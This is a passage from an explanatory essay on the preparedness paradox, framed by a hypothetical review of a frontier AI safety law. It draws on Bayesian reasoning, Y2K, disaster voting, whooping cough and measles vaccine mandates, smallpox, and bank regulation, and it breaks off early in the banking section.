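# AI safety rules that remove the evidence they are needed

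## Why few incidents under a safety rule do not show it is unnecessary

Legislators often pass a safety rule after an accident or a warning, and some years later they have to decide whether to keep, loosen or repeal it. Few incidents since then could mean that the rule is working or that it was never needed, so a low count alone doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. Governments have faced this problem with vaccines, banks, motorcycle helmets and voting rights, and they now face it with artificial intelligence.

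Suppose a legislature has passed a law on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, which statutes usually define by the computing power that went into training them. The law obliges developers to test each model for dangerous abilities and to keep safeguards on it. Five years later a committee reviews the law. Developers complain about the cost, and the file of serious incidents is nearly empty. One member proposes repeal and reasons like this:

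1. Very few incidents happened while the law was in force.
2. If the danger were serious, many incidents would have happened in those years.
3. So the danger is not serious.
4. A law against a danger that is not serious costs money and protects nobody.
5. So the legislature should repeal the law.

The argument's complaint about cost is fair, and its count of incidents can be accepted here, although it may be too low if nobody had to report them. Its mistake is the claim that a serious danger would have produced many incidents in those years. That would be true without the law, but the law was in force. The committee needs the counterfactual incident rate, meaning the number of incidents that would occur in the same period if the rule were absent, and the file doesn't include it. The tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept its damage small is called the preparedness paradox.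 US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this error to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are still dry.

People often confuse the preparedness paradox with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For example, most babies with Down syndrome have younger mothers, although each older mother has a higher risk. This results from how risk is distributed across a population and doesn't depend on anyone misjudging it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people instead used Rose's term for the complaint that restrictions had been pointless because the predicted deaths never came.

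A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that leads people to act in a way that prevents it from coming true. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants mend their ways, and the city survives. The preparedness paradox would arise only if the inhabitants then decided that there had never been any danger.

### How far a quiet year should change a reviewer's mind

It would be wrong to conclude that quiet years are worthless as evidence. They are worth something, and a small calculation gives the amount.

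A hypothetical reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the hazard is real. If it is, an average of four incidents a year would happen without the rule and 0.2 a year with it, so the rule prevents 95 percent of them. If there is no hazard, there are no incidents with or without the rule. The chance of seeing no incidents is exp(−m), where m is the expected number, if incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate. This formula comes from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

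With the rule in place m is 0.2 for one year, and exp(−0.2) is 0.82. A quiet year is 82 percent likely if the hazard is real and certain if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

0.5 × 0.82 / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45

So the reviewer should lower the estimate only slightly, from 50 percent to about 45. Someone who forgets that the rule is in place will use m = 4. Since exp(−4) is 0.018, that person will drop to about 2 percent and consider the question settled. The economist Joshua Aizenman has modeled bank regulation that loosens as calm years lower people's estimate of the risk.

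| Assumption about the rule | Quiet years | Expected incidents if the hazard is real | Chance of seeing none | Belief in the hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 95% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Forgotten | 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Prevents 95% | 10 | 2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Prevents 99.5% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 45% |

The more effective a safety rule is, the less its record shows about whether it is needed. Ten quiet years under a rule that is 95 percent effective are real evidence that it is unnecessary, and a reviewer can reasonably lower their belief that it is needed to 12 percent. If the rule is 99.5 percent effective, ten quiet years are only as much evidence as one quiet year under the 95 percent rule. Lowering the reviewer's belief to 5 percent would then take about 147 quiet years, instead of about 15.

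None of the figures in the last column is above 50 percent, though. Quiet years never make a hazard more likely, so a supporter who cites the lack of incidents as proof that the rule is needed is also mistaken. A quiet year does nearly eliminate the possibility that the hazard is real and the rule does nothing. If a real hazard with a rule that works, a real hazard with a rule that does nothing, and no hazard start out equally likely, their probabilities after one quiet year are roughly 45, 1 and 54 percent.

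Even if the hazard is unlikely to be real, the decision to repeal the rule should also depend on how much harm each incident would do. At a probability of 12 percent, repeal still adds almost half an incident a year on average (0.12 times the 3.8 incidents that the rule would prevent if the hazard were real). That increase is minor if the incidents are bicycle thefts but serious if they kill thousands of people, in which case a legislature might sensibly keep a rule that it thinks is probably unnecessary.

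### Hazards that could return, and attempts that leave a record

The calculation allows for a hazard that is real and for one that never was, but reviewers also meet hazards that used to be real. Suppose two villages flood, and one builds a levee while the other moves uphill. The first now has a suppressed hazard: the danger still exists, and the floods would return if the levee came down. The second has a removed hazard, and its council can stop paying for sandbags without harm. Neither village has any flooded houses, so that count does not show which kind of hazard a village has. Evidence that a rule worked is therefore not enough to justify keeping it, because the hazard it controlled may since have been removed.

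Better records can help, depending on how the rule prevents harm. A blocked attempt is a harmful act or event that the safeguard stops after it has started, as when a burglar alarm goes off while a thief is at the window. This leaves a record. A deterred attempt is one that the rule keeps from starting. If a thief notices the alarm from the street and goes home, there is nothing to record.

How much an empty log should lower belief in a hazard depends on whether the rule blocks attempts or deters them. Consider again the hazard of four incidents a year and the rule that prevents 3.8 of them. If the rule works entirely by blocking, and every block is logged, a real hazard should produce about four incidents or blocked attempts a year. The probability of a year with neither is then 0.018, and the careless reviewer's 2 percent is correct. If the rule works entirely by deterrence, the log of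 blocked attempts is empty whether or not the hazard exists, and belief should stay at 45 percent. If the rule works half by each, belief should fall to about 11 percent. An empty log is therefore useful evidence only if the reviewer can roughly estimate how much of the rule's effect comes from deterrence. A full log can also overstate the hazard, because some of the blocked attempts would have caused no harm anyway.

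### The useless-rule objection, and the year 2000 bug

The argument so far could also be used to defend a useless rule, because its defenders could credit the rule whenever nothing went wrong. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) made this complaint about the worldwide effort to repair computers before January 1, 2000. He argued that advisers who recommended thorough repairs ran little risk, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while those who recommended doing less would save their employers some money but take the blame for any failure.

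The objection is sound. All the results of the calculation above depended on the 95 percent figure, which the reviewer had to get from somewhere other than the incident count. A defender who can declare the rule 100 percent effective after the fact never has to change their mind, however many years pass without incidents. Resolving the disagreement requires evidence from outside the incident record, especially from a comparison group of places, people or systems without the rule, which can be used to estimate what would have happened without it.

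The year 2000 bug is a useful case because it seems to offer a test of whether precautions were needed. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so many programs would read 00 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on finding and fixing such code, though nobody knows exactly how much. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* reports an estimate by John Koskinen, the US government's Y2K coordinator, of $100 billion in the United States and the same amount elsewhere. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, put the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion and warned that the evidence for it was thin.

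According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Y2K bug caused hundreds of reported faults, but technicians quickly corrected most of them and there was no serious disruption. Some faults did cause harm. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* describes a hospital in Sheffield, England, whose software miscalculated mothers' ages for more than four months and produced about 150 wrong results. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down syndrome after hearing that their risk was low. The official inquiry found that the screening service's earlier success had made staff overconfident, so they explained the odd results away, the same mistake people make in the preparedness paradox, on a smaller scale.

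On January 1, Koskinen told reporters that he was pleasantly surprised and had expected more problems. In an interview on January 18, reported by USINFO (2000), he took the quiet as a sign that the repair work had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor. He may have been right, but he already knew about the repairs when he made his forecast. Seeing fewer failures than he forecast is therefore evidence that either the repairs worked better than he had thought or the danger was smaller. He mentioned only the first explanation, which was the more flattering one.

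Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger of Y2K in 1999, based his argument on the countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the United States and Australia planned to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. The countries that did little came through about as well as everyone else, as did small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems the sensible policy was "fix on failure", or repairing things when they break.

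Defenders of the spending reply that Italy also spent money on the problem. Thomas, who had run the consultancy Deloitte's international year 2000 services and so had a stake too, cited spending per telephone line, a rough stand-in for the number of computers, of $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. These figures narrow the gap a good deal, but they cover only 1999. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported the same research firm's estimate of total American spending as $134 billion, about four times the $34 billion on which the $195 figure was based. Since the Americans had started years earlier, the true gap was probably wider.

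The better reply is that late starters benefited from work others had already done. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body under United Nations auspices, reported that repairs cost one to two dollars per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because automated tools had improved. The early starters had also found out which kinds of equipment were worth checking. The Conversation pointed out that software makers issued their patches worldwide, which protected even customers who had never thought about the date problem. The comparison group had therefore received some of the treatment. The outcome data were also poor, since 32 countries reported no incidents to the Center's website even though the Senate committee knew of reliable news reports of many incidents in them.

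Quiggin's answer to the leak was that if Italy could wait and use other people's tools, Australia could have done the same. He also noted that, according to the official story, vast numbers of individual devices had to be checked, which nobody can do by borrowing tools. His point about devices seems right. But waiting works only for a country that can count on somebody else going first, and according to the Center, those who started early were the ones who depended most on computers.

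A more direct way to find out what would have happened without repairs was to set the clock forward on a system that had not yet been fixed. Thomas collected several such tests. Chrysler closed an assembly plant in 1997 and set its clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the payroll time clocks failed. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test in 1998, the reactor's computers shut the reactor down. These tests show a real hazard. But the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. The Senate committee wrote that forecasts in late 1998 had assumed that 2 to 3 percent of all chips built into equipment would fail, while testing a year later pointed to 0.001 percent.

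The objection that Y2K work was unnecessary was wrong about some of the work and largely right about the rest. Repairing payroll, payment and medical systems prevented failures, but inspecting everything with a chip in it mostly did not. The Senate committee still judged the whole expense justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. That is a defensible view of the decision, but it doesn't make the inspections useful. A committee reviewing an AI law should also expect to find that some of the required work prevented harm and some did not, and it will miss this if it asks only whether the law as a whole was needed.

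Some Y2K repairs only postponed the failure. Rewriting years with four digits removed the hazard, but a cheaper method called windowing kept two digits and told the program to read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. Such a program fails in 2020, when it reads 20 as 1920. Thomas said that no one knows how many of these systems are still running.

Hardly anyone tried to find out afterwards whether the Y2K repairs had been necessary. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and Quiggin found that the official accounting was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. An agency could have learned a lot by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and recording which ones failed. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that every side had claimed victory on the day and almost nobody had changed their mind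 since.

### What voters reward

Even if legislators understand that few incidents under a safety rule do not show it is unnecessary, their voters may not. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters or for paying out after them. It combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for about 3,100 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The model controlled for fixed differences between counties and for national swings in each election, so the results are based on how spending changed within a county from one election to the next.

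Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, but it was a much better investment. Each dollar cut damage by about $7.37 over the next election cycle and by about $15 in the long run. The $7.37 estimate is uncertain, as the study's standard error is compatible with anything from under $2 to about $13. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

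One explanation Healy and Malhotra offered is that the preparedness paradox applies to voting, because people can see a relief check but not the damage that a project prevented. Their data only partly support this. When they separated relief payments to individuals from relief spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. People can also see that a road has been cleared, so visibility alone does not explain the result. Voters may just like money that comes to them personally.

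The study also measured votes rather than opinions, and later work suggests that the two differ. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short conducted large national surveys of Americans, one of which used a non-random sample of 2,932 adults. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Results from real ballots were consistent with this support, since measures to fund disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures. Politicians seem not to know this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, describes legislators as typically believing that the public cares more about help after a disaster.

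Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention wins so few votes because voters seldom hear of it. A levee that holds doesn't make the news the way a flood does. Their respondents were told what each candidate had done, but real voters rarely are. If this is right, supporters of a successful safety rule could partly overcome its political weakness by publishing what it prevented, in a form that people can check, before years with few incidents lead everyone to believe there was nothing to prevent.

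## School vaccine mandates, whooping cough and measles

Every US state requires children to have certain vaccinations before they attend school or childcare. Measles became so rare under these mandates that many doctors had never treated a case, and some politicians now want to loosen or end the requirements. Vaccination is a good test of whether a low incident count means a safety rule is unnecessary, because several countries stopped vaccinating children against whooping cough, observed the effects, and started again.

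### Robert Chen's cycle

In the 1990s Robert Chen, a vaccine-safety specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described how a successful vaccination program can undermine itself. The World Health Organization publishes a version of his cycle, which Tanno, Berard and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Anaphylaxis*, summarize. It has five stages:

1. Before there is a vaccine, the disease makes many people ill. Nobody suffers side effects, because there is nothing to cause them.
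2. A vaccine arrives and the disease declines. Reports of side effects, real or mistaken, begin to appear.
3. Coverage, the share of people vaccinated, reaches its peak and the disease almost disappears. The press takes up a few cases of apparent vaccine injury, the public loses confidence, coverage falls, and the disease comes back.
4. The outbreak, or a new vaccine, restores confidence. Coverage rises and the disease declines again.
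5. If vaccination eradicates the disease, it can stop, and so do the side effects.

People may underrate a disease they no longer see, which is the preparedness paradox, but they also keep seeing the vaccine's side effects, which continue after the disease becomes rare. Suppose that a disease seriously harms 1,000 children a year in a country with a million births, and that the vaccine seriously harms one child in 100,000. Once nearly every child is vaccinated, the vaccine seriously harms about ten children a year and the disease perhaps none, so the vaccine may account for all the visible harm even though it is as safe as it was when introduced.

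### Whooping cough in Japan, Britain and Sweden

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection most dangerous to young infants. The original vaccine contained whole killed bacteria, and its side effects gave parents some reason to dislike it. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* (Decker and Edwards, 2021) reports that about half of children had minor reactions such as fever or swelling, five times the rate for a diphtheria and tetanus shot alone. Around 3 to 4 percent cried inconsolably for an hour or more, and about 0.06 percent had a seizure brought on by fever. Some doctors also blamed the vaccine for brain damage. Researchers now think that in some of these children the fever merely revealed Dravet syndrome, a genetic form of epilepsy, although a US review in the early 1990s found the evidence consistent with the vaccine causing acute brain illness.

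Japan introduced the whooping cough vaccine in 1949 and had 206 reported cases in 1971. In the winter of 1974–75 two children died within a day of their shots, and after heavy publicity Japan stopped vaccinating infants and toddlers. Estimates of the drop in coverage vary, but a common one is from about 80 percent in 1974 to 10 percent in 1976. In 1979 there were more than 13,000 cases, and Decker and Edwards put the deaths in the epidemic in the hundreds. Whooping cough peaks every two to five years anyway, but that cycle could hardly explain a 60-fold difference between 1971 and 1979.

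England and Wales had about 100,000 reported cases of whooping cough a year before introducing the vaccine in 1957 (Choi, Campbell and colleagues, 2016, *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales*). Cases fell until the 1970s, when publications suggesting a link between the vaccine and brain damage frightened parents. Vaccination coverage fell to about 25 percent, and large outbreaks followed in the late 1970s and the 1980s. An often-cited count for Great Britain is more than 100,000 cases and 36 deaths by 1978. Confidence returned slowly, and coverage reached 92 percent in 1992.

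Sweden gave up its whooping cough vaccine in 1979 for a different reason. Officials thought it hardly worked. The incidence of the disease then more than quadrupled, so the vaccine had still been preventing most of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

In all three countries, whooping cough rose after vaccination stopped and declined after it resumed. Because the dates differed between countries, this pattern is hard to explain by anything except the vaccine. The reason parents regained confidence is less clear. Britain went back to the old vaccine, so the outbreaks may have persuaded parents there. Japan and Sweden switched to acellular vaccines, which contain a few purified parts of the bacterium and cause far fewer reactions, so parents there may just have been more willing to accept them.

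Whooping cough can also return while vaccination coverage stays high. England and Wales had a resurgence in 2012, with more infant deaths, after 20 years of high coverage. Choi and colleagues fitted a transmission model to 60 years of case reports and found that the collapse of coverage in the 1970s could not explain it. The likely cause was Britain's switch in 2004 to an acellular vaccine, which protects less well against infection. *The relationship between mucosal immunity, nasopharyngeal carriage, asymptomatic transmission and the resurgence* (Gill, Rohani and Thea, 2017) describes the same pattern in the United States, where cases rose despite record vaccination. It cites data from a Californian health plan in which whooping cough became more common with each year of age up to ten, then fell almost to zero among those aged 15 and over, who had received the old vaccine as infants. So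 a reviewer who sees incidents rising should check whether the safeguard has changed before blaming people for abandoning it.

### East and West Germany

In a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed at the same time. Germany provides a comparison group because until 1990 it was two countries with similar populations and opposite policies. East Germany made whooping cough vaccination compulsory in 1964. West Germany recommended it for all small children in 1969, withdrew the recommendation in 1974 after anecdotal reports that the vaccine harmed the nervous system, and did not restore it until 1991.

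Hellenbrand, Beier and colleagues (2009), in *The epidemiology of pertussis in Germany*, assembled the results:

| | East Germany | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from 1974 to reunification | Compulsory | Recommended only for high-risk children |
| Childhood coverage | Over 90% in the 1980s | 50–60% in the south, 2–20% in the north |
| Yearly cases per 100,000 people | Under 1 by the late 1980s | 160–180 in the 1970s and 1980s |
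| Deaths, 1970–2007 | 9 | 231 |

The difference in cases is exaggerated because the two countries counted them differently. East Germany's figure covers only the cases that doctors reported under its reporting rule, and doctors miss or fail to report most whooping cough. West Germany had dropped its reporting rule after 1961, and its figure comes from regional surveys, which find far more cases. Deaths are a fairer comparison because a child's death is harder to overlook. After adjusting for West Germany's population, which was roughly four times as large, its death rate over the whole period was about six times East Germany's.

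The missing West German reports are a warning that a disease can be common even when no cases are on file. In 1980 the country had no national reports of whooping cough, although the disease was common there.

The East's mandate ended with reunification. Among children born there in 1989, 65.5 percent had received all four doses by the age of two. For those born in 1992, the figure was 46.3 percent, and whooping cough cases rose. Most parents had not turned against the vaccine, since 92.5 percent of the 1992 children had started the course, but many finished it late or not at all. Coverage at school entry rose to 95.9 percent by 2007 without a mandate. Whooping cough still continued to increase, mostly among adults and older children whose immunity had probably worn off, so only the early part of the rise can be attributed to ending the mandate.

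West Germany also fits Chen's cycle poorly. Officials had recommended the vaccine for only five years before they withdrew the recommendation, and the disease had not disappeared. A safety scare was enough to end routine vaccination even though parents could still remember whooping cough and could probably still hear it.

### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

A parent who remembers the disease and judges the risks correctly can still decide to skip a vaccine. If nearly every other child is immune, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to be exposed, and even a small risk from the vaccine may look larger than the risk from the disease. In 2004 the mathematicians Chris Bauch and David Earn used game theory to work out what happens when parents reason this way.

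Let *r* be the perceived harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived harm from the disease. The chance that an unvaccinated child will eventually catch the disease, π, depends on vaccine coverage, *p*. A self-interested parent vaccinates only if *r* is less than π. As coverage rises, π falls until it equals *r*, and the next parent then has no reason to vaccinate.

To find that point, the model needs R0, the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, each case infects fewer than one other person on average and the disease dies out. Below that level the disease persists, and in the long run it settles where each case infects exactly one other person. A fraction 1/R0 of the population is then still susceptible. Since a fraction 1 − *p* skipped the vaccine, the share of them who have escaped infection is 1/(R0(1 − *p*)),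 which gives:

π = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − *p*))

Setting π equal to *r* gives the coverage that voluntary choice produces:

*p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − *r*))

If self-interested parents think that the vaccine carries any risk at all, the share who vaccinate their children always stays below 1 − 1/R0, the level needed to eliminate the disease. The last few vaccinations would protect other people's children more than the parents' own.

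For measles, one case infects 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, a range that Newsroom America's *Voices for Vaccines Says U.S. Measles Cases Hit Record in 2026* (2026) relays from a pro-vaccine group and that textbooks also give. With an R0 of 15, elimination takes immunity in 93.33 percent of people. Assuming a perfect vaccine, the model gives:

| Perceived harm of vaccine relative to measles | Voluntary coverage | Children who eventually catch measles |
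|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.27% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 92.59% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 86.67% | 7% |
| 90% | 33.33% | 60% |

Free riding does little damage when parents judge the risks roughly correctly. Tanno and colleagues estimate that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes about two severe allergic reactions per million doses, while about 11 percent of Americans with confirmed measles in 2026 went to the hospital. At those rates, *r* is far below 1 percent, and voluntary coverage almost reaches the threshold. Coverage collapses, as it did in Britain in the 1970s, only if parents believe that the vaccine is nearly as dangerous as the disease or doubt that they would ever encounter it.

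The real threshold is also higher than the model's. Two doses of MMR are 97 percent effective, so 93.3 percent immunity takes about 96 percent coverage. The model also assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but unvaccinated families often live near one another, worship together and send their children to the same schools, so some towns can be far below the threshold even when the country as a whole is above it.

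A mandate penalizes refusal, for example by keeping the child out of school. If the penalty is *c*, measured on the same scale as *r*, a parent vaccinates when *r* is less than π + *c*. Once *c* is larger than *r*, vaccinating is the better choice even when the chance of infection is zero, so coverage can pass the threshold and stay above it. For parents who rate the vaccine a tenth as harmful as measles, the penalty only has to outweigh a tenth of the harm of a case of measles. But if a parent can avoid the penalty by signing a form, *c* is close to zero and vaccination is effectively voluntary.

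In the model, a parent may be right that their child can safely skip the measles vaccine because measles is rare, since one child barely changes national coverage. A legislator who uses the same argument to repeal a mandate is making a mistake, because repeal changes coverage across the whole population and measles may then stop being rare.

### Measles returns to the United States

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread there continuously. Travelers still brought it in, and the country averaged about 180 cases a year, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). Measles had become a suppressed hazard, with outbreaks that started from imported cases and soon ran out of people to infect.

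The United States had fewer than 300 measles cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that the CDC had confirmed 6,943 cases for 2026 by December 3. Earlier in the year, when the count was much lower, *U.S. measles cases top 5,000 in 2026* (Xinhua, 2026) had already called it the highest annual total since 1991. About 96 percent of the cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. On November 17 the Pan American Health Organization, which decides elimination status for the region, withdrew the country's status. A country loses it when one strain has circulated for 12 months. Canada had lost its status a year earlier.

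Even these counts are uncertain. The CDC lists 12 measles deaths for 2026 and state health departments list at least 15, and officials have not yet agreed on a standard definition of a measles death. The CDC total leaves out probable cases. In WJTN's *How hospitals, clinics in Pennsylvania are responding to the measles outbreak* (2026), an infectious disease specialist describes patients with five or six sick, untested relatives at home.

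Exemptions weakened school vaccine mandates before any state repealed one. Kindergarten MMR coverage fell from 95.2 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4 percent in 2025–26, leaving about 280,000 kindergartners at risk. PBS News' *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* (2026) reports that the exemption rate set a record for the fourth year running, with the vast majority of exemptions nonmedical. *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026), a review by the health policy research organization KFF, finds that recent changes in state policy have mostly made nonmedical exemptions easier to get.

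The order of events matters for anyone reviewing a safety rule, because vaccination coverage was already falling while the measles case count still looked good. A legislator who looked only at the case count in 2024 would have seen a few hundred cases in a country of more than 330 million people. The coverage and exemption figures, which measured the condition of the safeguard rather than the harm, gave the earlier warning.

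### The arguments for ending mandates

The two most prominent attempts to weaken school vaccine mandates in 2026 relied mainly on arguments other than the claim that measles and polio are no longer a threat. If years with few cases had turned politicians against the mandates, that claim should be common in their speeches.

On August 10, President Donald Trump signed an executive order recommending that all children receive vaccines against 11 diseases. The previous number was 18, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). The order also urges states to reconsider their school requirements, tells the Justice Department to sue states that lack religious and medical exemptions, and calls for splitting the MMR shot into three (Mosbergen, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*,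 2026).

The practical effect has been limited so far. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't change state law. In March a federal judge blocked an earlier attempt to shorten the federal schedule because the CDC had not consulted its advisory committee. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF judged an immediate or sweeping effect unlikely, partly because more states now set their policies independently of federal advice. *California maintains school vaccine rules despite Trump order* (Lambert, 2026) reports that California, one of those states, has left its school requirements unchanged.

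The order's official text, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), opens by comparing the United States with other rich countries, which recommend fewer vaccines. An earlier order (Federal Register, 2026) cites a federal assessment that most of those countries keep coverage high through public trust and education instead of mandates. This argument relies on a comparison group, which is the right kind of evidence, and it deserves an answer on its merits.

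The argument is partly correct, since Britain reached 92 percent coverage for whooping cough without a mandate, and reunited Germany eventually did better. But when a scare over the whooping cough vaccine spread through several rich countries in the 1970s, coverage collapsed in Britain, while school-entry laws kept American coverage up, as Decker and Edwards note. American parents heard the same alarming claims, and so many sued that most manufacturers stopped making the vaccine before Congress set up a compensation scheme and limited the lawsuits. A country that relies on trust can do as well as one with a mandate in ordinary times and much worse during a scare. The comparison also provides little evidence about what happens when a country drops its mandate while trust is already low, which is the American situation in 2026.

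Florida tried to become the first state to drop some of its school vaccine mandates. Governor Ron DeSantis and the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, launched the campaign in 2025. Its supporters often presented it as a matter of medical freedom, and Ladapo compared mandates to slavery. An objection based on freedom doesn't depend on how dangerous measles is, so case counts can't refute it.

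The campaign to end Florida's school vaccine mandates stalled on April 28, 2026, when the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring the issue to the floor. He said he was concerned about children going to school without vaccines "that have been working for decades" (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). Perez treated the vaccines' long record of success as a reason to keep the mandates. That counts against the simple idea that success makes a rule look unnecessary, at least among the politicians who have to vote on it.

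It isn't a perfect counterexample, because the quiet years had ended by then and measles was back in the news. Decades of low incidence also don't prove that a vaccine is needed. Perez's conclusion was still sound for measles, because trials and outbreaks had shown that the vaccine worked, and imported cases showed that the virus was still around.

### How much forgetting explains

Many American parents and doctors have forgotten measles. Before 2026, the Pennsylvania specialist had seen two cases in his career, the later one in the early 1990s. This forgetting may or may not be why vaccination coverage fell.

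The timing suggests that forgetting wasn't the main trigger. Coverage was still 95.2 percent in 2019–20, almost 20 years after elimination. If forgetting alone had caused the decline, it should have been well under way by then. Coverage fell during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, when clinics closed, children missed checkups, and vaccines became a matter of party politics. Missed checkups probably don't explain the whole decline, because children can catch up on them. Nonmedical exemptions usually reflect a decision rather than a missed checkup, and the exemption rate was still setting records in 2026.

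False claims about vaccine safety have also had official support. Trump cited autism when he signed an order on childhood vaccine recommendations (CBS News, *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism*, 2026). The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics replied, in Fierce Pharma's *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations*, that dozens of studies of millions of people show no link between vaccines and autism. In Canada, a researcher quoted in CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025) pointed to a shortage of family doctors and to cuts to public health funding and to outreach in religious and rural communities. These problems can lower vaccination coverage even among people who don't object to vaccines.

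There is some evidence on the other side. If parents skip vaccines because they no longer see the disease, demand should rise when it returns. Pennsylvania health department staff gave fewer than 1,000 MMR doses a month from January to July 2026 and about 3,500 in August, when cases jumped. *As measles continues to spread, health officials are seeing vaccine interest rise* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials elsewhere noticed a similar increase. But Bauch and Earn's model predicts the same response from parents who never forgot the disease, because an outbreak raises the risk of going unvaccinated. The Pennsylvania figures are also small and leave out doses private doctors gave.

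The most plausible explanation is that people who have forgotten a disease are easier to frighten about its vaccine, but something else triggers the scare. Decker and Edwards observe that worry about the whooping cough vaccine grew most where young parents and doctors had never seen the disease. The trigger in the 1970s was reports about brain damage, and in the 2020s it was probably the pandemic and the politics that followed. The scare in West Germany took hold without much forgetting, while vaccination in the United States did not collapse between 2000 and 2020 even as memory of the diseases faded. Reminding people how bad measles was may therefore help, but it won't address parents' distrust of the agency reminding them.

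### Why countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox

A vaccination rule can also outlive its purpose, and smallpox is the clearest example. The United States ended routine childhood smallpox vaccination in 1972, 23 years after its last case in 1949. The vaccine was dangerous by modern standards and killed nine Americans in 1968 alone. Such deaths became much harder to justify once smallpox was no longer a threat.

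The American decision to stop routine smallpox vaccination in 1972 differed from dropping the measles vaccine in 2010 because of the situation abroad. The domestic figures looked similar, with hardly any disease and some side effects from the vaccine. But measles was still circulating in much of the world in 2010, and any flight could bring it in. In 1972 an international campaign was driving smallpox out of its last strongholds in South Asia and the Horn of Africa. The United States bet that health workers could contain the occasional imported case until the campaign finished, and the bet succeeded. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and by the time the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the hazard had been removed almost everywhere.

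The organization required two years of active searching after a country's last known case, rather than relying on the absence of reports, and offered a reward to anyone who found another. As countries stopped vaccinating, millions of children were born with no protection. If the virus had still been spreading, it would have reached some of them, so each further year without a case was strong evidence that it had gone. Governments still keep smallpox vaccine in reserve because laboratories in the United States and Russia hold samples of the virus.

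## Bank regulation relaxed after long periods without a crisis

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money out for years. If too many customers withdraw at once, a bank can fail, and its failure may start withdrawals at other banks. Governments therefore require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and liquid assets, which a bank can sell quickly to meet withdrawals. These rules cost banks money every year, while a serious banking crisis may come only once in several decades. Unlike a reviewer of vaccine rules, who has at least some cases of disease to count, a reviewer of bank rules may have a record with no crises in it.

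*Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation* (Aizenman, 2009) models how voters respond to a long period without a crisis. Aizenman described the paradox in a magazine article: "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services."

### How quiet periods reduce regulation in Aizenman's model

The model starts with a country that has just liberalized its financial system. The reform exposes it to crises, but nobody knows how likely they are. In each period the public votes on how much to spend on regulation, and the spending lowers the chance of a crisis in the next period. If no crisis comes, people lower their estimate of the risk and vote again.

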